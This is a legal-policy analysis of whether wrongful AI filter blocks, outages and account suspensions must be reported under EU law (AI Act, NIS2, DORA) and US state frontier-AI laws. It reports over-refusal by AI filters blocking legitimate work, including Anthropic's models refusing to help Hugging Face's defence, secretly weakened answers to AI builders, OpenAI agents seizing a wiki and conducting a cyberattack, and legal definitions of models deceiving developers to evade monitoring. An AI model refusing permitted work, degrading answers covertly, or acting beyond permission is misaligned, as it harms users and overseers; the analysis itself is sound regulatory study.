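Utilities and AI providers can both become too cautious, because they may be held responsible for a disaster while their customers suffer most of the harm from an interruption. A utility may have to pay for a fire that its lines start, but its customers bear most of the losses from a shutoff. An AI provider may be blamed for an attack made with its model, but blocked users lose the time or the answer. Someone therefore has to make these companies take the harm to users into account. The CPUC tried to do this by stopping utilities from collecting revenue on power they had not delivered. Anthropic, by contrast, bills customers for some blocked requests.

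Most people who lose power in a shutoff live where a fire might burn, so they gain some protection in return, although a few lose power only because their line crosses a dangerous area. A biologist blocked by an AI filter, however, gets no more protection from the block than anyone else does.

Electricity customers also cannot switch to another local network during an outage. They can buy a generator or a battery, but many cannot afford one, which is one reason regulators impose detailed duties on utilities. Many blocked AI users can switch models, so the argument for utility-style duties is weaker for them.

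Lost electricity is much easier to measure than lost AI service. Everyone on a dead line has lost power, and the utility does not have to decide whether each household had a good reason to want it. The six-hour outage in event 1 is just as simple to measure, because every user loses 360 minutes. The suspended firm in event 3 loses 7,200 minutes, but averaged over 100,000 customers, that adds only 0.07 minutes to SAIDI. The blocked security team in event 2 and the withheld drug warning in event 4 cannot be counted until someone has judged that the filter was wrong.

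People notice a power cut, but they may not notice when an AI system uses a fallback or withholds an answer. A scheme that relied on complaints would therefore miss more AI failures than power cuts.

Finally, an attacker could use a filter's published rules to avoid triggering it, whereas publishing PG&E's thresholds does not affect the wind. An AI provider therefore has a better reason than a utility to show some details only to a regulator. High winds also usually end within a day or two, and the utility then restores power and explains what it did. The threat of AI misuse has no comparable end, and a filter can go on blocking legitimate users for months without any event that would naturally prompt a report.

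## What EU law counts as an incident

EU law has two groups of rules on reporting digital incidents. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the duty to report depends on whether an AI system has led to one of the serious harms the Act lists. Under cybersecurity laws such as the NIS2 Directive, it depends mainly on how many people lost a service and for how long. Wrongful blocks tend to trigger neither duty, because they rarely cause a harm that the AI Act lists and usually affect too few users at once to meet the cybersecurity thresholds.

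### Four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as any incident or malfunction of an AI system that causes at least one of these harms, whether directly or indirectly:

- The death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health.
- A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- A breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights.
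- Serious harm to property or the environment.

Losing access to an AI service can be the malfunction that leads to a listed harm, but it is not itself a listed harm. If a chatbot with ten million users fails for a week and nobody suffers more than inconvenience and lost work, the provider probably has nothing to report under the Act.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in robotic surgery, according to *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law. Most AI falls outside this group. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an estimate, made when the law was being drafted, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

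The deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

| Serious incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

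Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models on the market, to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents without undue delay. They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. This is the duty that matters most to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system.

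### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The duty for general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining that power, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. For uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

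The new dates apply to the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and set most of the requirements for them. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the amendment did not explicitly postpone it, so read literally it took effect on 2 August 2026, the date still shown on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But providers have nothing to report under Article 73 until the classification rules apply, because no system is legally high-risk before then. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, also gives the later dates for the reporting duty.

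Many older systems will remain exempt after those dates. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly, and the amendment extends this exemption to new units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. A private clinic could therefore buy a medical system in 2029 that is exempt from the reporting duty because the manufacturer first sold that model in 2027.

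Under the amendment, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will generally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. This change doesn't apply to AI in regulated products or critical infrastructure.

### Downtime counts, but only if something is beyond repair

The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It does not appear to have adopted a final version, since Latvijas Banka's page still described the guidance as a draft in August 2026. The draft is therefore the best evidence of how the Commission reads the definition of a serious incident, but it is not binding, and several of its lists end in an ellipsis where the Commission had yet to add examples. The law firm DLA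 Piper (2025) noted that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague and that industry had criticised them for causing confusion.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives four examples of an incident or malfunction: misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary system downtime and unexpected behaviour. An outage is temporary downtime, and a false positive looks like a misclassification, so both can meet the first half of the definition.

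The second half is much harder to meet, especially for infrastructure. The Commission would call a disruption serious if, for example, it threatened the supply of basic goods or disrupted "social and economic activities". Almost any long outage of an important service could do that. But the disruption must also be irreversible, and the Commission's examples are drastic:

- Someone has to rebuild physical infrastructure or replace specialised equipment that is not readily available.
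- Water, soil or air becomes contaminated.
- Essential records, such as patient data, are lost and nobody can reconstruct them.
- A rail junction or power substation is permanently disabled and would take years to replace.
- A satellite is destroyed.

None of the interruptions described earlier would be an irreversible disruption by these standards, even if an AI system had caused them. Optus restored emergency calls after 14 hours, PG&E switched its lines back on, and Fable 5 returned after 19 days. The Optus failure could still count as an incident because of the deaths linked to it, but leaving thousands of people without a working emergency number would not be enough on its own.

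An AI service is most likely to meet this test by losing records, since software can usually be restarted. If a provider mistakenly banned a hospital and then permanently deleted its patient files, the loss might qualify, but a ban that only made the files unreachable for a week would not.

If a provider cannot tell within two days whether the damage is permanent, the Commission wants an initial report anyway. A company still trying to recover corrupted records, for example, should report before it knows whether it can. As a result, a few of the reported outages might later turn out to be reversible.

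The Commission says that an incident reported under NIS2 for severely disrupting a service also counts as serious under the AI Act if an AI system caused it and the disruption is irreversible. The irreversibility condition excludes most of what companies report under NIS2.

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI for electricity, water, gas, road traffic or digital infrastructure need to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because NIS2 and the EU's law on critical entities already cover disruptions in those sectors. One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that decides which areas lose power during a shortage and systematically cuts off poorer neighbourhoods. The discrimination, rather than the loss of power, makes this reportable under the AI Act.

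### Whether a filter can malfunction by working as designed

The draft defines a malfunction as any function of an AI system "not performing as intended", or a failure to achieve the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. The Commission also describes an incident as an unplanned and unprogrammed deviation in performance. A provider could use this wording to argue that its filter's mistakes are neither malfunctions nor incidents.

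The argument for excluding wrongful blocks from the definition is that the provider chose the filter's threshold knowing that it would block some harmless requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If a provider's documentation states that the filter blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests, and it does, the filter has achieved its stated performance and no single block deviates from it. A provider could then remove most wrongful blocks from the definition by accurately predicting how often they will occur.

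This reading excludes too much. Every classifier has an expected error rate, so if documented errors did not count, the Commission's own example of "misclassifications" would cover very little. The Commission also says that an incorrect analysis of a medical scan can lead to a serious incident, and it does not exempt systems with a documented error rate. A filter that blocks a doctor's question because it classifies it as an attempt to poison someone makes the same kind of error as a system that misreads a scan.

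The provider's position is stronger when a block follows a deliberate rule. After August 2026, for example, Anthropic's filter continued to divert virology questions away from Fable 5. When the filter diverts a question that is about virology, it has classified the question correctly and handled it as Anthropic planned.

Even then, the Act's definition refers to the whole AI system, not just the filter. The hospital's system in event 4 is meant to warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations. If it gives no warning, it has failed to perform as intended, whether or not the filter followed its rules. This argument is harder to make about a general chatbot, because its provider normally tells customers that it may refuse some requests.

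### A withheld warning that injures a patient

Event 4 resembles one of the European Commission's examples, in which an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot. The Commission treats an error as causing a harm if the harm probably would not have happened without it. That would cover a doctor who prescribed two drugs because no warning appeared. Serious harm to health includes an illness that puts someone in hospital or prolongs a stay there, so event 4 could meet the definition even if the patient fully recovered.

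The AI Act may still not require a report of the injury. If a high-risk AI system is a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. In a 2017 case brought by the French trade association Snitem, the EU's Court of Justice held that software which uses a patient's data to detect dangerous drug combinations is a medical device. The system in event 4 is almost certainly a medical device too.

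The manufacturer would instead have to report the injury under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Unlike the AI Act, that law also covers incidents that might have led to death or a serious decline in health. If a pharmacist noticed the dangerous combination before the patient took the drugs, the manufacturer might still have to report the missing warning. The case would not meet the AI Act's definition, because nobody came to harm.

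Under any of these laws, an incident can be reported only if someone notices it. Three organisations may be involved: the hospital, the firm that sells the medical system and the provider of the model inside it. The filter belongs to the model provider, but the firm that sells the system has the duty to report. If that firm's software receives a refusal with an ordinary success code and displays nothing, the firm may never learn what happened. Its reporting deadline would then never start, a weakness that the Optus failure also exposed.

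Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to inform the provider immediately when they discover a serious incident. The Commission takes this to mean within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. The provider must investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The Commission counts software updates, changed settings and modified logs as possible alterations. This restriction could be a problem with AI filters, because a model provider might adjust its filter soon after an error without knowing that the error hurt anybody.

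### Rights and property

The Commission would count a breach of fundamental rights as an incident only if the interference was significant and large-scale. Most of its examples involve AI systems that wrongly exclude people, such as job applicants rejected because of their ethnicity or borrowers turned down because of where they live. It also mentions a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of certain ethnic backgrounds.

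These are false positives too, but they harm people the AI system judges on someone else's behalf, rather than its own users. Wrongly refusing a bank's customer a loan could be part of a serious incident, unlike wrongly refusing to answer a biologist's question. A filter that blocked requests in Arabic far more often than the same requests in English would be closer to the Commission's examples and might count as discrimination, although a general chatbot's provider would have to report it under Article 55, if at all.

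The small firm in event 3 might argue that losing its account harmed its property. The Commission's tests seem designed for physical goods, since they include whether the owner can still use the property for its intended purpose and whether the damage exceeds 5% of its purchase price. The Commission also considers the effect on people's livelihoods, which would help a firm that could not work for five days. But it also considers whether the loss is permanent, and this firm got its account back. The firm would have a better case if the provider had deleted its documents.

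### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI systems, not for the models inside them. The Commission fills this gap for general-purpose models partly by relying on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025 that OpenAI and other leading developers have signed. Following the code's Commitment 9, which covers serious incidents, helps a provider show that it complies with Article 55.

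The code keeps the limits of 2, 10 and 15 days and adds a 5-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, such as the theft of its weights. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, after the first report the signatory sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keeps the records for five years. The Commission issued a standard form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

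The code also refers to near misses, a term that does not appear in the AI Act. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), an article for a training company, signatories must consider near misses when they identify systemic risks. They must also reassess their safety framework, or update the report on a model, if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the model's risks are no longer acceptable. They do not have to report each near miss to the AI Office.

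Signatories to the code would probably not record a wrongful block as a near miss. They use near misses to judge systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers that come from what a model can do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A filter that refuses too much does not add to those dangers. A wrongful block can still be a near miss in the ordinary sense. For example, a security team that loses two hours to refusals but still stops an attack has escaped a harm that the filter made more likely. The code's reporting rules do not appear to mention over-blocking.

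Signatories could easily find evidence of safeguards blocking legitimate users. The code suggests that they watch public forums and social media for patterns in how people use their models, and users often complain about refusals there. A provider that monitors these sites for misuse would also see the complaints, but could leave them out of its reports.

The penalties also encourage blocking. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking their obligations, which include reducing systemic risks. The AI Act has no comparable fine for blocking legitimate users.

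The 2026 amendment gave providers another reason to filter. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that can foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council list refusal training, content filters and usage restrictions among the suitable safeguards, and state that the ban on non-consensual images does not cover medical uses such as mammograms. A provider could break the ban by filtering too weakly, but not by blocking a radiologist's mammogram.

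### OpenAI's report about a wiki

Companies sometimes report events that do not clearly meet the definition. In 2026, OpenAI sent the Commission a serious incident report about AI agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their own messages. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report, but did not say when it arrived or which article OpenAI had filed it under.

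On the day the Commission confirmed the report, Hennis (2026) concluded in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that the episode fell below the Act's threshold. Nobody had died, critical infrastructure had kept running, and filling a wiki with chatter fell well short of serious harm to property. He suggests that OpenAI filed anyway for two reasons. The code's signatories agree that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes filing less risky. OpenAI had also just acknowledged that it needed to disclose more, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad.

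The OpenAI case shows that a provider may report more than the law requires, but it is weak evidence that providers would voluntarily report their filters' mistakes. OpenAI's agents had acted in public and without permission, and the company's leaders had reportedly known for weeks before it disclosed the episode. A provider would face far less pressure to report a few refused requests from one security team.

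Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, although providers may not have to report similar incidents in future. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about it. During the same attack, Anthropic's models refused to help with much of Hugging Face's defence. Anthropic probably did not have to report those refusals, because they led to no known harm of the kind the Act lists.

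The Commission's later questions also concerned dangerous behaviour and did not cover users who had lost service. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

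### NIS2 and the thresholds for cloud services

The NIS2 Directive is the EU's main cybersecurity law for important services, including energy, transport, health care and digital infrastructure. It defines an incident as an event "compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or of services that people reach through a network. An event can qualify without injuring anyone or causing permanent damage.

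Companies must report an incident if it is significant, for example because it has severely disrupted their services or could do so. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. Where appropriate, they must also tell the customers whose service may suffer.

Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 turns the word "significant" into numbers for cloud companies and some other digital businesses. For a cloud service, any one of the following is enough:

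| What happened | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The service was completely unavailable | More than 30 minutes |
| The service had limited availability | More than one hour, for over 5% of its EU users or over 1 million of them, whichever is smaller |
| The incident killed someone or considerably damaged someone's health, or could have done | One person |
| The provider lost money directly, or could have done | Over €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower |

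The regulation has further criteria for theft of trade secrets, malicious access and compromised data.

For a service with 4 million EU users, the 5% threshold is 200,000 people. For any service with more than 20 million, the threshold stays at 1 million. These thresholds work much like the American user-minutes and leave out small groups for the same reason. For example, a filter could block every security team in a mid-sized country for a month and still affect fewer than 200,000 people.

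A much broader block could also count, because the regulation's preamble says a service has limited availability if it is much slower than usual or if some of its functions do not work. When Fable 5 launched, it answered almost no biology questions. If biology counts as a function, every user was affected, and the service was far above the threshold from its first hour. If only users who asked about biology count, the share affected might have been well below 5%. Anthropic could also argue that Fable 5 had never offered biology, so its availability was not limited.

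Under the regulation, a provider must treat repeated small incidents as one significant incident if they have the same apparent cause, happen at least twice in six months and together pass the threshold for financial loss. A filter that makes the same mistake every day may not qualify, because the threshold measures only the provider's own loss. If the filter wrongly blocks hundreds of customers, they may lose a great deal while the provider loses almost nothing, particularly if it bills for the blocked requests.

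### Whether NIS2 applies to AI providers and their filters

NIS2 does not list AI developers as a sector. The best argument for including them is that they offer a cloud service, which the directive defines as on-demand access to a flexible pool of shared computing resources. According to its preamble, this includes software that customers use over the internet. A business that sends requests to Claude or GPT through an API pays for work done on the provider's shared machines, much as it would with other online software.

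The argument against is that the customer buys answers rather than computing resources. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe does not administer a pool of servers. This objection seems stronger for a consumer chatbot than for an API, but accepting it would also exclude much ordinary business software that the preamble seems meant to include. National authorities or courts would have to settle the question.

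Amazon and Google certainly run cloud services, and sell access to AI models through them. A model's failure might therefore be reportable if customers bought access through a large cloud company, but only arguably so if they bought it from the developer.

If the directive covers an AI provider, the next question is whether a deliberate block "compromises" the availability of a service. The directive's definition does not mention the cause of the loss, so on a literal reading, a block qualifies if a filter stops a legitimate user from using a service they are entitled to.

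But in security work, "compromise" usually means that a protection has failed, and a filter is a protection. The implementing regulation also excludes scheduled interruptions and the planned effects of scheduled maintenance. A provider could argue that this exclusion means nothing it does on purpose is an incident. A regulator could equally argue that the exclusion covers only interruptions scheduled in advance, and that other deliberate interruptions are still potential incidents. A provider sets its filter's threshold in advance, but it does not schedule when the filter will block a particular hospital.

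The clearest case of an incident is a safeguard that malfunctions, as when a fault at OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts in June 2026. Nobody had decided to suspend those users, so the fault compromised their access under any reading of "compromised". Whether the incident was significant would depend on how many EU users it affected, and OpenAI's log does not include that number.

A single mistaken block is the case least certain to count as an incident, but for most users this makes no practical difference because one customer is far below the reporting threshold. But the regulation sets no minimum number of users for damage to health. If the AI provider in event 4 is a cloud company and the block is an incident, the patient's injury makes it reportable. It would also be reportable if the doctor had caught the mistake, as long as withholding the warning could have caused considerable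 damage to the patient's health.

NIS2 may also apply to the blocked customer. A hospital or an energy company that suffers a cyberattack must report it, and the final report must describe the likely cause and how the organisation responded. If an AI provider's refusals slowed that response, the organisation could say so in the report. The authorities would then learn about the refusals from the customer, but only in the few cases where they happened during a reportable attack.

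Since 11 September 2026, the newer Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to report severe incidents that affect their products' security, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. A filter that wrongly refuses a request does not make the product less secure, so this duty would rarely apply.

### Banks under DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to report major IT incidents, including those that make their services unavailable. It defines an incident as an event that the financial company itself did not plan. A bank blocked by an AI provider's filter did not plan the block, even though the provider may have planned the filter carefully. The definition therefore largely avoids the argument over whether a deliberate block counts as an incident.

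Suppose a bank uses an AI model to screen card payments for fraud. The provider's filter mistakes descriptions of fraud for attempts to commit it, and the bank cannot approve payments for three hours. An incident in a critical service is generally major if it passes two of the thresholds set under DORA, which include more than two hours of downtime and an effect on more than 10% of the service's clients. If 12% of the bank's cardholders could not pay, the bank would probably have to report the incident. Its first notice would be due within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it.

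The bank, not the AI provider, would file this report. This helps because the bank knows which payments failed and does not have to prove that its requests were legitimate. But one bank sees only its own losses. If the same filter disrupted 50 smaller firms and none of them passed the thresholds, no financial regulator would hear from any of them.

### The four events under EU law

| Event | AI Act | NIS2 and DORA |
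|---|---|---|
| 1. Six-hour chatbot outage | No report, because no listed harm followed | The provider reports if it counts as a cloud company, since the whole service was down for over 30 minutes; a bank reports if the outage caused a major failure of its own services |
| 2. Filter blocks a security team's logs | No report unless the delay led to a listed harm | The attacked company may have to report the attack; the AI provider probably reports nothing |
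| 3. Firm loses its account for five days | Almost certainly no report | No report, because one firm is far below the thresholds |
| 4. Filter withholds a hospital's drug warning | Meets the definition if the harm is serious, but the injury is reportable under medical device law | The AI provider might have to report the injury if it is a cloud company and the block is an incident |

Event 2 could become reportable if the attackers did lasting damage. If they had permanently destroyed a hospital's patient records while its security team was locked out of the model, the refusals might have indirectly led to an irreversible disruption. But it would be hard to prove that the records would probably have survived without the refusals. Even Hugging Face, which reconstructed the attack on its systems in detail, has not blamed the refusals for any of the damage.

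Whether a report is required also depends on the date. If all four events happened in December 2026, Article 73 would not yet apply to the medical system in event 4, and the AI Act would require a report only if the model's provider owed one under Article 55. Only the six-hour outage, which hurt nobody, would have a good chance of leading the AI provider to file a report.

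## What AI laws in the United States and Asia count as an incident

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most powerful AI models to report dangerous incidents. The three state laws define an incident in almost identical words, and more narrowly than the EU's AI Act, under which serious harm to one patient's health can be enough for a report. None of the three lists the loss of an AI service as an incident.

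California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Members of Congress have proposed three federal laws on the same subject, but none has passed.

### One definition in three states

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

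- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

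New York replaced the original text of its RAISE Act with one much closer to California's law. The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists the same four forms of incident as California's. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also uses the list.

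All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
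- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The main differences between the states are in the deadlines and penalties.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer whose model is developed, deployed or operating in the state | Every frontier developer |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that it happened |
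| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The Illinois penalties come from an earlier text of the bill, also published by the Illinois General Assembly. In all three states, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

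A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York's reporting duty applies to these developers regardless of revenue. The penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller frontier developer must still report, but these laws set no fine if it doesn't.

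Hospitals and other deployers have no duty to report under these laws unless they train frontier models themselves. The laws would not cover a medical system built on a smaller model at all.

### Whether a wrongful block could ever qualify

An injury alone does not make a wrongful block reportable. If a filter withheld the same drug warning in many hospitals and 60 patients died, the death toll would be high enough for a catastrophe, provided the deaths counted as one incident. But the model would not have helped anyone build a weapon or carried out a cyberattack. A person who withheld the warning by mistake might be negligent, but would not normally be guilty of murder or assault.

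The best argument for including such a case is weak. Because the laws do not define "evading" or "loss of control", a lawyer could argue that the model evaded its user's control when the doctor wanted a warning and the system did not give one. But the filter did what the developer built it to do, and a refusal leaves the developer in control of the model. If refusing a user's request counted as evasion, the safeguards that these laws encourage would be evidence of a dangerous model.

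Secretly weakened answers, like those Fable 5 at first gave people building frontier AI systems, don't fit the definition either. They may mislead users, but the laws cover only a model that deceives its developer, and here the developer chose the restriction.

Lost service could be part of a reportable incident if an attack caused it. If a frontier model acting on its own shut down a power grid and more than 50 people died, its developer would have to report the harm. The laws also count intangible property towards the $1 billion threshold, which might include destroyed business records but not a fall in share value. In both cases the model would have to cause the loss by doing something dangerous, which it does not do when a safeguard stops it from answering.

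OpenAI's models carried out the cyberattack on Hugging Face, but it would probably be reportable in California only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The refusals by Anthropic's models fit the definition even less. Each developer reports only incidents involving its own models, so even if OpenAI had been required to report the attack, Anthropic would not have had to explain why its models refused to help Hugging Face.

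The four test events have the same result in all three states.

| Event | Reportable in California, New York or Illinois? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Six-hour chatbot outage | No | Nobody is hurt, and a technical fault is not loss of control |
| 2. Filter blocks a security team's logs | No | The attack might qualify if a frontier model carried it out and caused catastrophic harm, but the block would not |
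| 3. Firm loses its account for five days | No | Losing access is not one of the four forms |
| 4. Filter withholds a hospital's drug warning | Almost certainly not | A patient is injured, but the developer has not lost control of the model |

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, so it would not help the patient in event 4. If the hospital noticed the missing warning while doctors could still treat the patient, the model's developer would have no duty under these laws to alert anyone.

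### What blocked users could still learn or report

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents in all three states. A hospital could use the form to complain about a filter, but it would have to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and it could not do so convincingly. The states must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

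Another duty is more useful to blocked users. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish the model's intended uses and "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". A rule that diverts virology questions to a weaker model seems to be such a restriction. If the developer published it, a virologist could see that a block followed the rule, but not how often the filter blocks people the rule allows. The duty also may not cover later changes to the filter, since a developer can make them without substantially modifying the model.

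The developer must also give people a way to contact it. Unlike the US rules on blocked calls, the AI laws do not require a developer to answer a complaint or restore service.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them for breaking it. A company could therefore be fined for loosening a filter further than its framework promised, but probably not for blocking too many researchers. A developer could change this by adding a limit on wrongful blocks to its framework, but the state might then be able to enforce that limit, which gives a cautious company a reason to leave it out.

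Whistleblower protections have the same focus. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose a violation of the act or a serious danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who warned the authorities that a filter was blocking hospitals would usually have to rely on the state's more general employment law.

New York has the clearest route to wider reporting without a new law. Its office may consider additional reporting rules if they would "facilitate safety and transparency" in keeping with the Act's purpose. The office could argue that a filter makes a catastrophic cyberattack more likely when it stops defenders from investigating attacks, and ask developers how often their filters block such work. A rule about a small firm's suspended account would be much harder to justify, because that has little to do with catastrophe.

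Even if the states collected such information, the public might see little of it. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests and will publish anonymous summaries instead. California's first summary is due from 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by the start of 2029.

### Why the states chose a narrow definition

The laws are meant to warn governments about dangerous new abilities in AI models. California's legislature found that prompt reports would help the state respond if such abilities "may pose a threat to the public". The Illinois bill's sponsor spoke of a responsibility to "confront the catastrophic risks", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. A report of a wrongly blocked biology question is of little use for this purpose, because it doesn't show that a model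 has become more dangerous.

California also based its definition on a recommendation from an expert group that the governor set up after vetoing an earlier bill. The group advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning dangers beyond those people already accept from older technology such as search engines. Losing access to an online service would not be an obvious priority under this test because it is an old problem, although filters that misjudge a doctor's question are a newer problem.

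Amendments made "to address opposition concerns" narrowed the definition further, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed. One amendment limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. As a result, a developer doesn't have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody is injured and the theft doesn't fit any of the other three kinds of incident. Other amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

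Low thresholds could also make serious warnings harder to find among trivial reports. This argument is not in the committee's analysis, but it is supported by the law's requirement that California review every incident report a developer files. A service that wrongly blocked 10,000 requests a day would produce 150,000 cases within the state's 15-day deadline. This is a good reason not to require a report on each block, but the state could still require a periodic total.

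The committee's analysis warns that if health care and finance rely on a few models, a flaw in one of them could cause failures across a whole sector. It also quotes the expert group's advice to combine compulsory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. SB 53 lets the public report incidents, but only the four kinds that developers must report, so the law creates no duty to report lost service despite the committee's warning about dependence.

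### Three federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main approach | Power over models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations assess models; no binding federal safety standards | The government can block dangerous models |
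| MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need a licence for advanced models | A model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside AI companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt |

The original FRONTIER Act defined an incident more broadly than the states do. Its text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), counts stolen weights and loss of control as incidents even if nobody is hurt. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced that version on 23 July. The bill grew out of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which did not require actual harm either, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

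The July bill therefore covered some near misses, but only those involving dangerous models. It would count a theft that injured nobody, but not a withheld drug warning that a pharmacist caught in time. It still did not list loss of service. Trahan has since revised the bill, so its final definition could differ.

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, but that liability would not require them to report refusals.

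### When the government blocks a model

A government order can cut far more people off from a service than a filter does. The state laws would probably not have required Anthropic to report the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026, because a reported way around a model's safeguards is not one of the four forms of incident.

An emergency halt to a model already in use could stop work at thousands of businesses, whereas a refusal to approve a new model leaves users with the tools they already have, although they may miss the new model's benefits. The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, while most of its other measures would not start for 18 months.

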